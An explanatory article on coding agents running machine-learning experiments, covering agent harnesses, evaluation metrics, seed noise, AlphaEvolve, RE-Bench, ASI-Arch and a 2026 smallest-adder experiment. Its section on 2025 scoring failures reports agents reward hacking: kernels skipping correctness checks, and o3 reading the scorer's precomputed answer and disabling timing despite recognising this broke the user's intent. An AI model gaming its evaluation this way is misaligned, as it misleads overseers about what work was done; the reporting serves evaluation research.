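# Coding agents as research assistants: what automated machine-learning experiments show about their strengths and failures

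## What it means to give a research task to a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and act on the output over many steps. Programmers first used these agents to write and repair software. Researchers also give them whole experimental tasks in machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program learns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. In 2024, Lu and colleagues presented The AI Scientist, a system that generated ideas, ran code to test them and wrote up the results. Tasks in 2026 range from finding the smallest model that can add, which two agents attempted in February, to running training experiments overnight, which an agent does in autoresearch, a project from March. In each task, the agent changes a program, runs it and gets back a score. Most disagreements about this work are about that score and whether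 an improvement came from a good idea, patient tuning, luck or a flaw in the scoring.

### The model and its harness

A language model by itself only produces text and cannot open a file or start a program. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka describes an agent as a control loop around the model. Programmers call the software that runs this loop the harness, and it gives the model its tools, instructions, memory and limits. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) records the widest use of the word, which covers everything in an agent except the model.

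UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a university lecture from August 2026, divides one step of an agent into layers. The model writes a request, for instance to run a set of tests. The harness checks the request against its permissions and passes it to the operating system, which carries it out. The harness then adds the output ("2 failed, 14 passed") to the text the model reads next, and the model chooses another step. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools and answers the user.

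The results people credit to a model also depend on its harness. The same lecture cites a test by the software company LangChain on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. LangChain rebuilt the harness while keeping the model the same, and the score rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The change that helped most was a rule requiring the agent to run a check on its work. Under the old harness, the agent had reread its code, decided it was fine and stopped.

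### One research cycle

A research task puts a second, slower loop around the first. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, wrote theirs out line by line. They gave one agent the job of designing an image-recognition network, and over about ten weeks it submitted some 150 training jobs. In each pass the agent does the following:

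1. It reads the log of earlier experiments.
2. It proposes one change, with a written reason for expecting the change to help.
3. It edits the code and checks that the new version stays within the limits on size and computing time.
4. It submits a training run and stops until the run has finished.
5. It reads the score and enters it in the log with a short interpretation.
6. It keeps the change if the score beats the best so far. Otherwise it restores the old code.

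Each pass allows only one change because, if two things change and the score moves, nobody can tell which one moved it.

The last step makes this a keep-or-discard loop, a form of hill-climbing, which means searching by small steps and keeping each one only if it improves on the best result so far. This kind of search can get stuck at a result that no small step improves, even if better results exist. For example, if a redesign needs three changes before it improves the result, the agent has to make all three at once, because the loop would discard the first change on its own. Safdar and Saadeldin noticed that their agent favoured small, safe changes, which they attributed mostly to the keep-or-discard rule and less to the model's own caution.

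### From a training run to a score

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers called parameters. Before training, a program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vocabulary is the set of all possible tokens. At every position in the text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the actual next token had probability *p*, the loss at that position is −ln *p*. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters, one batch of text at a time, to lower the average loss.

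A low loss on the training text may only mean that the model has memorised it. Experimenters therefore set some text aside and use it only for testing. The average loss on this held-out data is called the validation loss, and a lower value is better.

Loss per token has one awkward property. A larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer and longer tokens, and a longer token is harder to guess, so two models with different vocabularies are not doing the same exercise. The usual remedy is bits per byte (BPB), the validation loss expressed as the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text. (A byte is the unit in which computers store text, roughly one per English letter.) The conversion takes two divisions:

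BPB = (loss per token ÷ ln 2) ÷ bytes per token

Dividing the loss by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it from natural-logarithm units to bits. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026), an analysis of a contest in training very small language models, gives real token lengths. On the contest's text, tokens averaged about 2.4 bytes with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and about 3.7 bytes with a vocabulary of 8,192. The losses in this example are chosen for illustration.

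| Vocabulary | Loss per token | Bits per token | Bytes per token | BPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.04 | 2.94 | 2.4 | 1.23 |
| 8,192 | 3.15 | 4.54 | 3.7 | 1.23 |

The second model looks far worse on loss per token, but the two models have about the same BPB, close to the contest's starting score of 1.2244.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that BPB depends on the vocabulary, although many papers call it independent. They test untrained models that give every token the same probability. These models have learned nothing, so they should all get the same score if BPB is independent of the vocabulary. But the loss is 10 bits per token with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 13 bits with 8,192. Dividing by the token lengths in the table gives 4.17 and 3.51 BPB, so the larger vocabulary scores 0.66 BPB better before training begins. This bias matters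 when an agent can change the vocabulary. If every run uses the same tokenizer on the same text, bytes per token is constant and BPB ranks the runs exactly as the loss does.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared models with different tokenizers on four benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and programming. Lower BPB was only weakly correlated with better task scores, with a coefficient no stronger than −0.30. BPB is a good measure of how well a model compresses text, but people often want something else from a model.

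### The parts an agent can change

Most of the models in these experiments are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer begins with a token embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. A positional encoding adds information about the token's position, which the model needs to tell the 3 in 30 from the 3 in 13. Attention then lets each position draw on information from other positions, giving more weight to some than to others. A feedforward layer (also called an MLP) processes the result at each position separately. Attention and a feedforward layer together make up one block, and a model stacks several blocks. The starting model in the contest that Paudel and Sheshappanavar studied had nine. The last step turns the final list of numbers into probabilities for the next token.

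The parameters are the numbers in all these tables and layers. Training usually sets them, though a person can write them by hand in a tiny model. The optimizer is the rule that uses the measured loss to adjust the parameters, and the learning rate controls the size of those adjustments. Training overshoots and may collapse if the rate is too high, and it runs out of time before the model has learned much if the rate is too low.

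An agent with access to the training code can change any of this. Raising the learning rate by a tenth is tuning, while replacing attention with another mechanism is design. Both can lower the score by the same amount, so it is impossible to tell from the score alone which kind of work an agent has done.

### When a better score is not a better model

Training starts from random parameter values and usually shuffles the data. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Seed noise is the variation in results between runs of the same experiment with different seeds.

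*Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports training a small language model of 5,463,872 parameters five times, changing only the seed for the starting values. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss (lower is better), ranged from 13.79 to 13.90. Suppose an agent gets 13.90 on its first run, then edits a comment in the code, trains again with a different seed and gets 13.79. A keep-or-discard loop would log a 0.8 per cent improvement from a change that did nothing. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares the remedy to checking a ruler by measuring one object twice before claiming that two objects differ in length.

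Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) point out in *AutoScientists* that a lucky run, once accepted, becomes the baseline for every later comparison, so in a long search one such run can distort many later decisions. Their system estimates the standard deviation between seeds and accepts a gain immediately only if it is more than twice that size. For a smaller gain, it trains again with a second seed and keeps the change only if both runs beat the current best.

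Held-out data also become less reliable with repeated use. A loop that checks the validation score a hundred times and keeps whatever raises it gradually fits its choices to that particular text, even though no model trained on it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score overstated accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The obvious protection is to test the result on further data that the search never used. Shin (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, added such a test after letting agents search for better forecasting methods.

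After many accepted changes, it is rarely clear which ones matter. An ablation shows how much one component contributes by removing it, leaving the rest unchanged, and measuring again. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes doing this for settings by starting from the final configuration and returning each altered setting to its default, one at a time.

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting how it is measured, without doing the intended task. A simple case would be a model trained on the validation text, which would get an excellent, very low BPB on that text but be no better at predicting anything else. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 contest entries with scores below 0.9 from their analysis because they suspected a leak of this kind. The best verified score was 1.058. A leak can also be an honest mistake, which would produce the same score.

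### Three things to delegate

A person can hand a coding agent different parts of research: running an experiment, choosing the next experiment, or choosing the question. In the first case, the person says which setting to change, and the agent changes it, trains the model and reports the loss. In the second, the person supplies a goal and a way to score results, and the agent decides what to try. In the third, the agent decides what is worth finding out and what would count as an answer.

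In 2026, a person usually sets the research question, and the agent chooses and runs the experiments. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide, places this arrangement at the top of its scale of autonomy. The researcher provides an idea, goals, metrics and a list of what has already failed, and the agent works without waiting for approval between experiments. Safdar and Saadeldin divided the work in much the same way. They wrote the question, the constraints and the budget, and the agent chose every hypothesis.

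Researchers can still influence the choices they leave to an agent. Late in their run, Safdar and Saadeldin added five example directions to the agent's instructions, and the agent's later hypotheses included adaptations of all five, although formally the agent still chose them. Anyone who wants to know how much of a result came from an agent has to read its instructions as well as its log.

Developers' own ratings are similarly uneven. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), core contributors to the open language model rated the autonomy of their AI tools from 1 to 5 for each kind of work. Running experiments was rated at level 4, which means the AI plans, executes and repeats within objectives that people define. Designing model architectures and learning algorithms was rated at level 2, and no rating for it exceeded 3. These ratings are impressions, so the gap between the tasks is more reliable than the exact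 levels.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses the single term "direction-setting" for both choosing questions and choosing experiments. That is reasonable for a report about who controls an AI company, but it merges two abilities that can mostly be distinguished in experiments with coding agents. The paper also reports that, by the AI company Anthropic's own count, its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still set the higher-level directions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) likewise lists the ability to find questions that are "important rather than merely tractable" among the remaining human strengths.

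### Why the tests are small

An agent in a keep-or-discard loop gets a result only when a run ends. If each run takes five minutes, as in the language-model comparisons by Gao and colleagues, the agent can finish nearly a hundred in an eight-hour night, minus the time it spends thinking. The median run in Safdar and Saadeldin's project took two and a half hours, and at that length the agent can finish three in the same night.

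Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports an analyst's summary of the set-up that autoresearch made popular: one file that the agent may edit, one metric that it can test objectively, and one fixed time limit for every run. A single file is easy to read in full and to restore. A single metric allows the agent to decide whether to keep a change without human input. The fixed time limit makes changes comparable, because a change that improves the model but slows training must help enough to make up for the lost training steps. Andrej Karpathy, the researcher who built autoresearch, expects the method to work for any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a proxy requiring less compute, such as training a smaller network.

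Small runs are also quick enough to repeat, so an experimenter can measure seed noise and run ablations, which is rarely practical with a model that takes months to train. However, a change that helps a tiny model in a five-minute run may do nothing for a large one. Whoever picks the metric also picks the research question, so this kind of task can test how well an agent chooses and runs experiments, but not whether it could have found a question worth asking.

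## Before 2026: from fixed search algorithms to agents that write the training code

Researchers automated parts of machine-learning experiments long before language models could write code. The older programs chose among options that a person had listed. Between 2023 and 2025, language models began to rewrite the program being tested, so a search could find designs that nobody had listed, as well as flaws in the scoring.

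### Search over a fixed list

Hyperparameters are settings that a model does not learn during training, such as the learning rate, the number of layers and the number of examples in each batch. Safdar and Saadeldin describe the classical search for good hyperparameters as divided among separate components. A proposer picks a combination, an evaluator trains a model with it and measures the result, and a selector chooses what to keep. A person fixes the options in advance. Five learning rates, four depths and three batch sizes, for example, give 60 combinations. Random search picks combinations at random, without using earlier scores, while Bayesian search uses those scores to estimate which untried combination is most promising.

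Neural architecture search applies the same method to the design of the network. In 2016, Zoph and Le trained one neural network to write descriptions of others, choosing each layer's properties from a list of options. Their program built and trained each network described, then used its accuracy on held-out data as a reward to train the first network to propose better designs. Later versions replaced the first network with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes randomly altered copies of good designs.

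These methods can find combinations that no person would have tried, but only among the options they are given. For example, a search over layer sizes will never produce the attention mechanism. One benefit of this restriction is that the search method has no access to the code that scores its proposals.

### A language model as the proposer

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, used a language model as the proposer. A person wrote a program with one function left open, plus code to score the result. The model read earlier versions of the function that had scored well and wrote a new one. The system ran the new version and kept it in a pool if it worked.

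DeepMind followed FunSearch with a more general system, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025 (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed a test that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve could edit whole files of several hundred lines in any language, and its tests could run for hours on specialised chips. It needed thousands of samples from the language model, while FunSearch used millions.

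The user of AlphaEvolve marks the blocks of code that may change and supplies a function that scores any version. In each step, the system draws a parent program and a few others from its database and shows them to a language model along with their scores. The model replies with edits, each specifying the text to find and its replacement. The system applies the edits, runs the new program and stores it with its score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to mathematics, compares this process to natural selection. The search draws on a population of programs, so a program slightly worse than the best can still become the parent of a better one, unlike in a keep-or-discard loop.

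AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids of numbers) that uses 48 multiplications of single numbers and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method uses 64, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49.

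It did so by improving a program that searches for such methods. Google DeepMind (2025) says the system started from a minimal code skeleton and, over 15 successive mutations, changed the optimizer, the initial values, the loss function and the range of settings to try. The result is easier to trust than a lower validation loss because anyone can confirm the 48 multiplications by working through the algebra. That check isn't affected by random seeds and doesn't rely on held-out data, which becomes less reliable with repeated use.

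### The first tests of agents as experimenters

Unlike AlphaEvolve, whose controller fixes the order of the steps, a coding agent chooses its own. MLAgentBench, released by a Stanford University group in 2023, was an early test of such agents on machine-learning experiments. In each of its 13 tasks, the agent received a working program and some data, and it succeeded if it improved on the starting result by at least 10 per cent. The best agent in the published comparison, built on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, succeeded in 37.5 per cent of attempts on average. Success rates ranged from 100 per cent on a well-known older dataset to zero on recent contest problems. The models had probably seen solutions to the older problems in their training text, so the high success rates there may partly reflect memorization.

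MLAgentBench did not compare agents with skilled people given the same time. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, made that comparison in November 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended research-engineering tasks. In one, the agent must shorten the running time of a training script without changing the model it produces. In another, it must write a faster kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor. METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. They made progress in 82 per cent of the attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24 per cent.

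| Total time per task | Best agents compared with the experts |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Agents scored about four times as high |
| 8 hours | Experts narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | Experts scored about twice as high |

METR let an agent divide its time into several separate attempts and counted the best one. The 32-hour figure for people also combines different eight-hour attempts, so nobody worked on one solution for 32 hours. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts, which helps most early on, when a person has barely finished reading the code. One agent wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts did, but the experts gained more from each added hour. Researchers repeated the comparison in 2026 with stronger models on the NanoGPT speedrun.

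### Two failures of scoring in 2025

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processors. Sakana claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm the speedups. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system was exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluation code to skip the correctness check in some cases. Sakana admitted this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

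Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a public test of AI-written kernels, describes a trick of this sort. The evaluator first runs trusted code, which leaves the correct answer in memory. It then runs the new kernel and reads the output from the same region of memory. If the kernel does nothing, the correct answer is still there, so the kernel passes the check and records a very short run time.

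Although the flaw discredited the announced numbers, Import AI still predicted that AI-driven optimization would produce at least one widely used CUDA kernel by the end of 2025. Three months later, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had improved matrix-multiplication kernels that Google used to train language models, including the model that AlphaEvolve itself used.

Sakana's system combined a language model with an evolutionary search that rewarded high scores, so it might have found the flaw by chance. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) showed agents exploiting the scoring in ways that are much harder to call accidental. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 for a fast kernel, it wrote code that searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled the step that made the timing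 accurate. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

On HCAST, METR's broader set of software tasks, o3 hacked the reward in 0.7 per cent of runs. On RE-Bench it did so more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of at least 30 per cent, and on one task it did so in every run. METR suggests that the difference arises partly because the agent can see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench but generally cannot on HCAST. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different harnesses. METR found the cases by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model flag suspicious runs. Each method missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates could be higher.

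Asking o3 not to cheat had almost no effect. METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times, and o3 planned a hack in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences. The human experts had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who used a comparable trick. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

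A one-week student project, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, repeated the test on the training-script task, where the simplest hack is to copy the reference model and skip training. A second language model judged all ten of o3's runs to be hacks. Telling o3 that it could not copy the reference model changed nothing, but warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the number of hacks to three in ten. With only ten runs per version of the prompt, this shows that wording can matter but gives only a rough idea of how much.

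METR removes the successful hacks it finds from its published capability scores, so those hacks do not by themselves invalidate the comparison with experts. But the final score from an agent's run is not enough to tell whether the agent made the program faster or disabled the timer.

### ASI-Arch and the claim of automated discovery

In July 2025, a group based mainly in Shanghai released a paper on discovering model architectures, the same subject as the neural architecture search of 2016. The paper was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that beat a Go champion in 2016. It called the group's system, ASI-Arch, the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research. The group has since revised and retitled the paper. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the current version, makes more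 modest claims.

ASI-Arch searched for better forms of linear attention. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead updates a fixed-size summary token by token, which needs less computation on long texts but loses information. Starting from an existing design called DeltaNet, language-model agents proposed changes, wrote the code, trained the models and analysed the results, using about 150 notes from human papers.

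The system ran 1,773 experiments on models of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the candidates beat DeltaNet. The group trained about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, counted 105 as state of the art, and trained five at 1.3 billion. The best of the five beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on an average of 14 benchmarks, compared with 0.34 points for Mamba2, a strong human design.

Critics objected to the talk of superintelligence and suspected that the winning designs had been lucky. Luck is a serious possibility, since Allen-Zhu (2025) reports that in architecture research generally, noise often dominates comparisons between designs at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training text. ASI-Arch's final models trained on 15 billion tokens. The ASI-Arch paper's results table lists a single score for each model, and one benchmark can change the average substantially. For instance,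 Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, scores 0.58 points lower than the original on average, mostly because it scores 6.6 points lower on one test of yes-or-no questions.

The best model in the table gained 1.52 points over DeltaNet on the eight benchmarks that guided the search, but 0.25 on six that the search had not used. Xu and colleagues take the five finalists' average gain of 0.29 points on the new benchmarks as evidence against overfitting. But the small size of that gain fits the pattern that Hu and Tang measured in self-improvement loops, where scores shrink on fresh questions.

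The five finalists also trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet on the same hardware and used 42 to 99 per cent more memory. With equal computing time, DeltaNet could have been trained on more text, so the comparison does not show how much of the finalists' advantage would have remained.

The original paper also claimed a "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of successful designs rose almost linearly with the number of experiments. The same pattern would appear if a constant share of candidates passed the threshold by luck. Two later, much shorter reruns of the search followed nearly the same curve of improvement. This supports the claim that the search reliably raises its own score at small scale, but it does not settle whether the large models are better.

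Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the origin of each design idea. Among the 105 best designs, it traced 48.6 per cent of the ideas to the human papers, 44.8 per cent to the system's earlier experiments and 6.6 per cent to neither. By this classification, ASI-Arch mostly recombined known parts, which is useful engineering but falls well short of the comparison to AlphaGo in the paper's title.

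### What 2026 overtook

At the end of 2025, the evidence suggested that agents were better at short, well-specified searches and people were better at anything that needed sustained progress. The second conclusion soon became outdated. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran an agent for eight days to improve a research agent's code. Seven of its 99 proposals raised the score on hidden data, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so progress continued late into the run. On all four outside benchmarks, the final version matched or beat a research agent that people had developed over two years.

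The case for automated architecture search also became stronger. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave every design the same total computation, so a design that needed more computation per token had to train on less text. They also rejected any candidate whose training steps took at least 1.2 times as long as the baseline's, a limit that would probably have excluded several of ASI-Arch's finalists. At 1.3 billion parameters, their agents' best design beat a recent human design in every test category. However, the training budget was equivalent to 100 billion tokens for a reference model, the scale at which Allen-Zhu warns about noise.

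The concern about scoring has held up better. On kernel-writing tasks, Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking in 55 per cent of runs by their starting agent, 32 per cent by an improved agent and 39 per cent by the human-built agent.

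## February 2026: two agents are asked for the smallest model that can add

In February 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft Research, asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to train the smallest transformer that could add two 10-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy. Given the same prompt, Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters and Codex produced one with 1,644. Papailiopoulos called the experiment Addition Under Pressure.

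Any computer can add such numbers with one instruction, so nobody needed the models. The task makes a good test because a person can check every answer exactly and a tiny model trains quickly. The score is also easier to interpret than the benchmark averages in the ASI-Arch dispute, because a model with 1,644 parameters is smaller than one with 6,080 whatever the seed. Luck still affects whether a model of a given size learns to add.

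### The prompt

According to *How Small Can a Transformer Get?*, a summary by the Tsinghua University data-science group Data Party THU, the agents had to train a standard autoregressive transformer from scratch. An autoregressive model writes its answer one token at a time, using the tokens it has already written to choose the next. The agents could decide how to turn the two numbers into tokens, but they had to use ordinary code with no learned parts. The input could not contain the answer, and the model could not use a calculator. These rules meant that the transformer itself had to do the addition, and all its parameters counted toward the size the agents were trying to minimize.

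Each agent had one machine, with limits on graphics memory and time. The prompt also required manual monitoring and adjustment of settings, which presumably ruled out a large automated sweep. Each agent had to deliver its model, code, training curves and a full log of what it tried and why. Papailiopoulos set the question, the metric and the threshold, and left the choice of experiments to the agents.

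The test used at least 10,000 random held-out pairs of numbers, and an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. An answer can have 11 digits, so if errors in different digits were independent, a model would need to get each digit right about 99.91 per cent of the time to pass. Memorising the answers is infeasible because there are 10²⁰ possible pairs.

### How a small transformer adds

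Papailiopoulos divides addition into lining up the digits in each column, adding each pair, and passing any carry to the next column. Attention lines up the digits, and the feedforward layer then adds them. The answer can convey the carry because each digit the model writes becomes part of its input.

Carrying is the hard part of addition, and how hard it is depends on the order in which the model writes the digits. Take 457 + 248 = 705. In ordinary order, the model must write the 7 first. The hundreds sum to 6, so 7 is correct only if the tens carry. The tens sum to 9, so they carry only if the units do. The units sum to 15, so both columns carry. If 457 becomes 451, the total is 699, so changing the last digit of an input can change the first digit of the answer. With 10-digit numbers, the first digit can depend on all 20 input digits, and a small model has to compute it in one pass through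 a layer or two.

With every number reversed, the same sum reads 754 + 842 = 507, and the model starts with the units.

| Step | Digits in the column | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 and 8 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 and 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 and 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Each step now needs only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. The model can work out the carry from the digits already written, so it doesn't have to store it. A column produced a carry exactly when the digit written for it is smaller than the sum of its two input digits. In step 2 the model wrote 0 for a column whose input digits sum to 9, so it must carry 1 into step 3.

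*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) found that models trained on three-digit addition with answers in ordinary order levelled off slightly above 85 per cent accuracy, even with 10,000 training examples, while models trained on reversed answers learned to add perfectly. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) explains that reversal makes carries run in the same direction as the model writes. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) found that during training on five-digit addition, the loss falls more slowly for the higher digits because they depend on carries from the lower ones.

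Codex's model used the reversed order, a method published more than two years earlier. This is evidence that the agent could apply a known idea to a new goal, which is not discovery but is a large part of ordinary research.

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) examines a trained model with 57 parameters, built with Claude's help, that is small enough to make the division of labour among its parts easy to see. The model places the ten digits at equal intervals along an arc of a circle, so three numbers define the whole token table. Attention uses only the positions, and two units in the feedforward layer detect carries. With only one of these units, the model got about 60 per cent of its tokens right.

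Random sums seldom contain long chains of carries. A carry passes through a column only when the column's two digits sum to 9, which happens one time in ten, so each extra column makes a chain ten times rarer. A model that failed whenever a carry had to pass through three columns in a row would still get about 99.7 per cent of random sums right. A model can therefore meet the 99 per cent target without learning a complete method of addition.

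### Scaling down or changing the tokens

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6,080 | 1,644 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 99.04% |
| Layers | 2 | 1 |
| Main method | Systematic scaling | Digit pairs as single tokens |

Claude Code kept a generic design and searched for the smallest version that worked. Papailiopoulos records that it found a "phase transition" at a width of 16, meaning that 16 numbers represent each token inside the model. At that size, accuracy jumped from failure to success instead of improving gradually. The agent needed only 99 per cent accuracy but stopped at a model with perfect accuracy, perhaps because there was no slightly smaller model that was only slightly worse.

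Most of the 6,080 parameters are in the attention and feedforward parts of the model's two layers. Attention normally uses four square grids of numbers, so at a width of 16 it takes 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 parameters per layer, or 2,048 in total. The feedforward part of each layer expands each token's 16 numbers to 48 and shrinks them back, which takes 2 × 16 × 48 = 1,536 parameters, or 3,072 across both layers. If the model adds no extra constants to these grids, 960 parameters remain for the token table, the positions and everything else.

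Codex's model must divide its parameters quite differently. There are 100 possible pairs of digits, and an ordinary token table needs a row for each. The model's leaderboard entry does not list a width, but a full table and standard attention would not fit into 1,644 parameters at any width above 11. At a width of 8, for example, the table would take 800 parameters, attention 256 and everything else 588. Codex would then have used about half its parameters to represent the input, in exchange for a shorter sequence and a single layer.

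The benefit of pairing digits depends on which two digits form a pair, which the entry's short description does not specify. If they come from the same column, one from each number, the conversion code has already lined up the digits and the model has two tasks left. If they are neighbours within one number, each number shrinks from ten tokens to five, but the model has to add two-digit numbers in one step. Either choice changes how the numbers are represented, which shrinking a fixed design would never have done.

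Codex won easily by the metric in the prompt, with a model 3.7 times smaller than Claude Code's. But its model only just met the accuracy threshold, scoring 99.04 per cent, or about 96 wrong answers in 10,000 when the limit was 100. The sampling error on a test of that size is about 0.1 percentage points, so the same model could fail on a fresh set of sums. Anyone who wanted a reliable adder would pick Claude Code's model, but accuracy beyond the threshold did not count in this task.

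The threshold that Claude Code found, a width of 16, was a limit of its own design and training recipe rather than a property of addition. Yeb Havinga, an entrant on the leaderboard that Papailiopoulos later opened, used Claude Code to train a model with a width of 7 and only 777 parameters, which scored 99.69 per cent. This model had one layer instead of two, and its training followed a curriculum, a planned order of examples that usually starts with easy ones.

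### Smaller models from Liu and Litzenberger

Researchers posted much smaller models within days. Ziming Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, called Claude Code's result "not bad" but thought the search had been too narrow. Liu argued that a good researcher, human or AI, should explore different architectures as well as tune the settings within one. A recurrent network, which keeps a small memory from one step to the next, could probably add with fewer than ten parameters, using one unit for the current digit and another for the carry. Liu felt this was too much of a cheat, since a transformer has no such memory, and replaced attention with a short convolution.

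A convolution combines each position with a few neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. Liu's covers three columns, ideally with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. In 457 + 248, the columns sum to 6, 9 and 15, so the result for the hundreds is 6 + 0.9 + 0.15 = 7.05. The whole-number part, 7, is the correct digit with the carry included. For 451 + 248, the result is 6 + 0.9 + 0.09 = 6.99, which gives the correct digit, 6. The feedforward layer only has to drop the fraction and, when the result is 10 or more, the leading 1.

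Liu expected this construction to reach 99.5 per cent, because it fails only when a carry comes from further away, and admitted to "somewhat hacking the 99% target". But 99.5 per cent is the accuracy for single digits, and the prompt's target was for whole sums. A digit is wrong if the two columns below it both sum to 9 and a carry arrives from beneath them, which happens about once in 200 digits. In a 10-digit sum this can happen in eight places, so the construction would get only about 96.5 per cent of whole sums right. The network that Liu trained can do better because it stacks two convolutions, which together cover five columns. It needed 181 parameters because weights in such unequal proportions are hard to find by training, and some units can stop responding altogether.

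Liu's advice is good in general, but it is a little unfair to these agents. If the prompt required a standard transformer, as Data Party THU reports, an agent that removed attention would have broken its instructions. The agents may have searched narrowly because they lacked imagination or because the task was narrow, and this experiment doesn't show which.

Alex Litzenberger wasn't impressed by the agents' results and guessed that 100 parameters or fewer would be enough. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a model whose weights Litzenberger set by hand, without training. The model keeps the digits in ordinary order. Attention adds up all the digits, each multiplied by its power of ten, so the model holds the whole sum as one number and doesn't need to carry column by column. The powers of ten come from ALiBi, a positional encoding that makes attention fade with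 distance, here by a factor of ten per position.

For 457 + 248, the total is 705. The model picks the largest digit that fits in the hundreds place, 7, which leaves 5. No tens fit into 5, so it writes 0 and then 5. The usual 32-bit number format holds only about seven digits accurately, so the model computes in 64 bits to handle 11-digit totals.

Litzenberger counts 36 parameters, or 95 if the count includes identity matrices, which pass numbers through unchanged. Further conventions about sharing and fixed patterns could lower the count to about 12. The parameter count of a hand-built model depends heavily on what people agree to count, although it had looked like a score without noise.

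The agents had to find their weights through training, so the factor of 45 between the hand-built model and Codex's doesn't show that a person beat Codex at the same task. Litzenberger doubts that training could ever find the hand-built design. Its outputs are so large that training would probably become unstable, and hardly anyone trains in 64-bit precision. The design proves that a transformer of that size can represent addition, but not that one can learn it from examples, which is usually harder.

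Litzenberger wrote almost all the code without AI. Litzenberger briefly tried debugging it with Claude Code, which kept "correcting" unusual choices that were intentional and, as far as Litzenberger could recall, fixed none of the bugs. This was one short trial, but it is consistent with the generic design that Claude Code had produced for Papailiopoulos.

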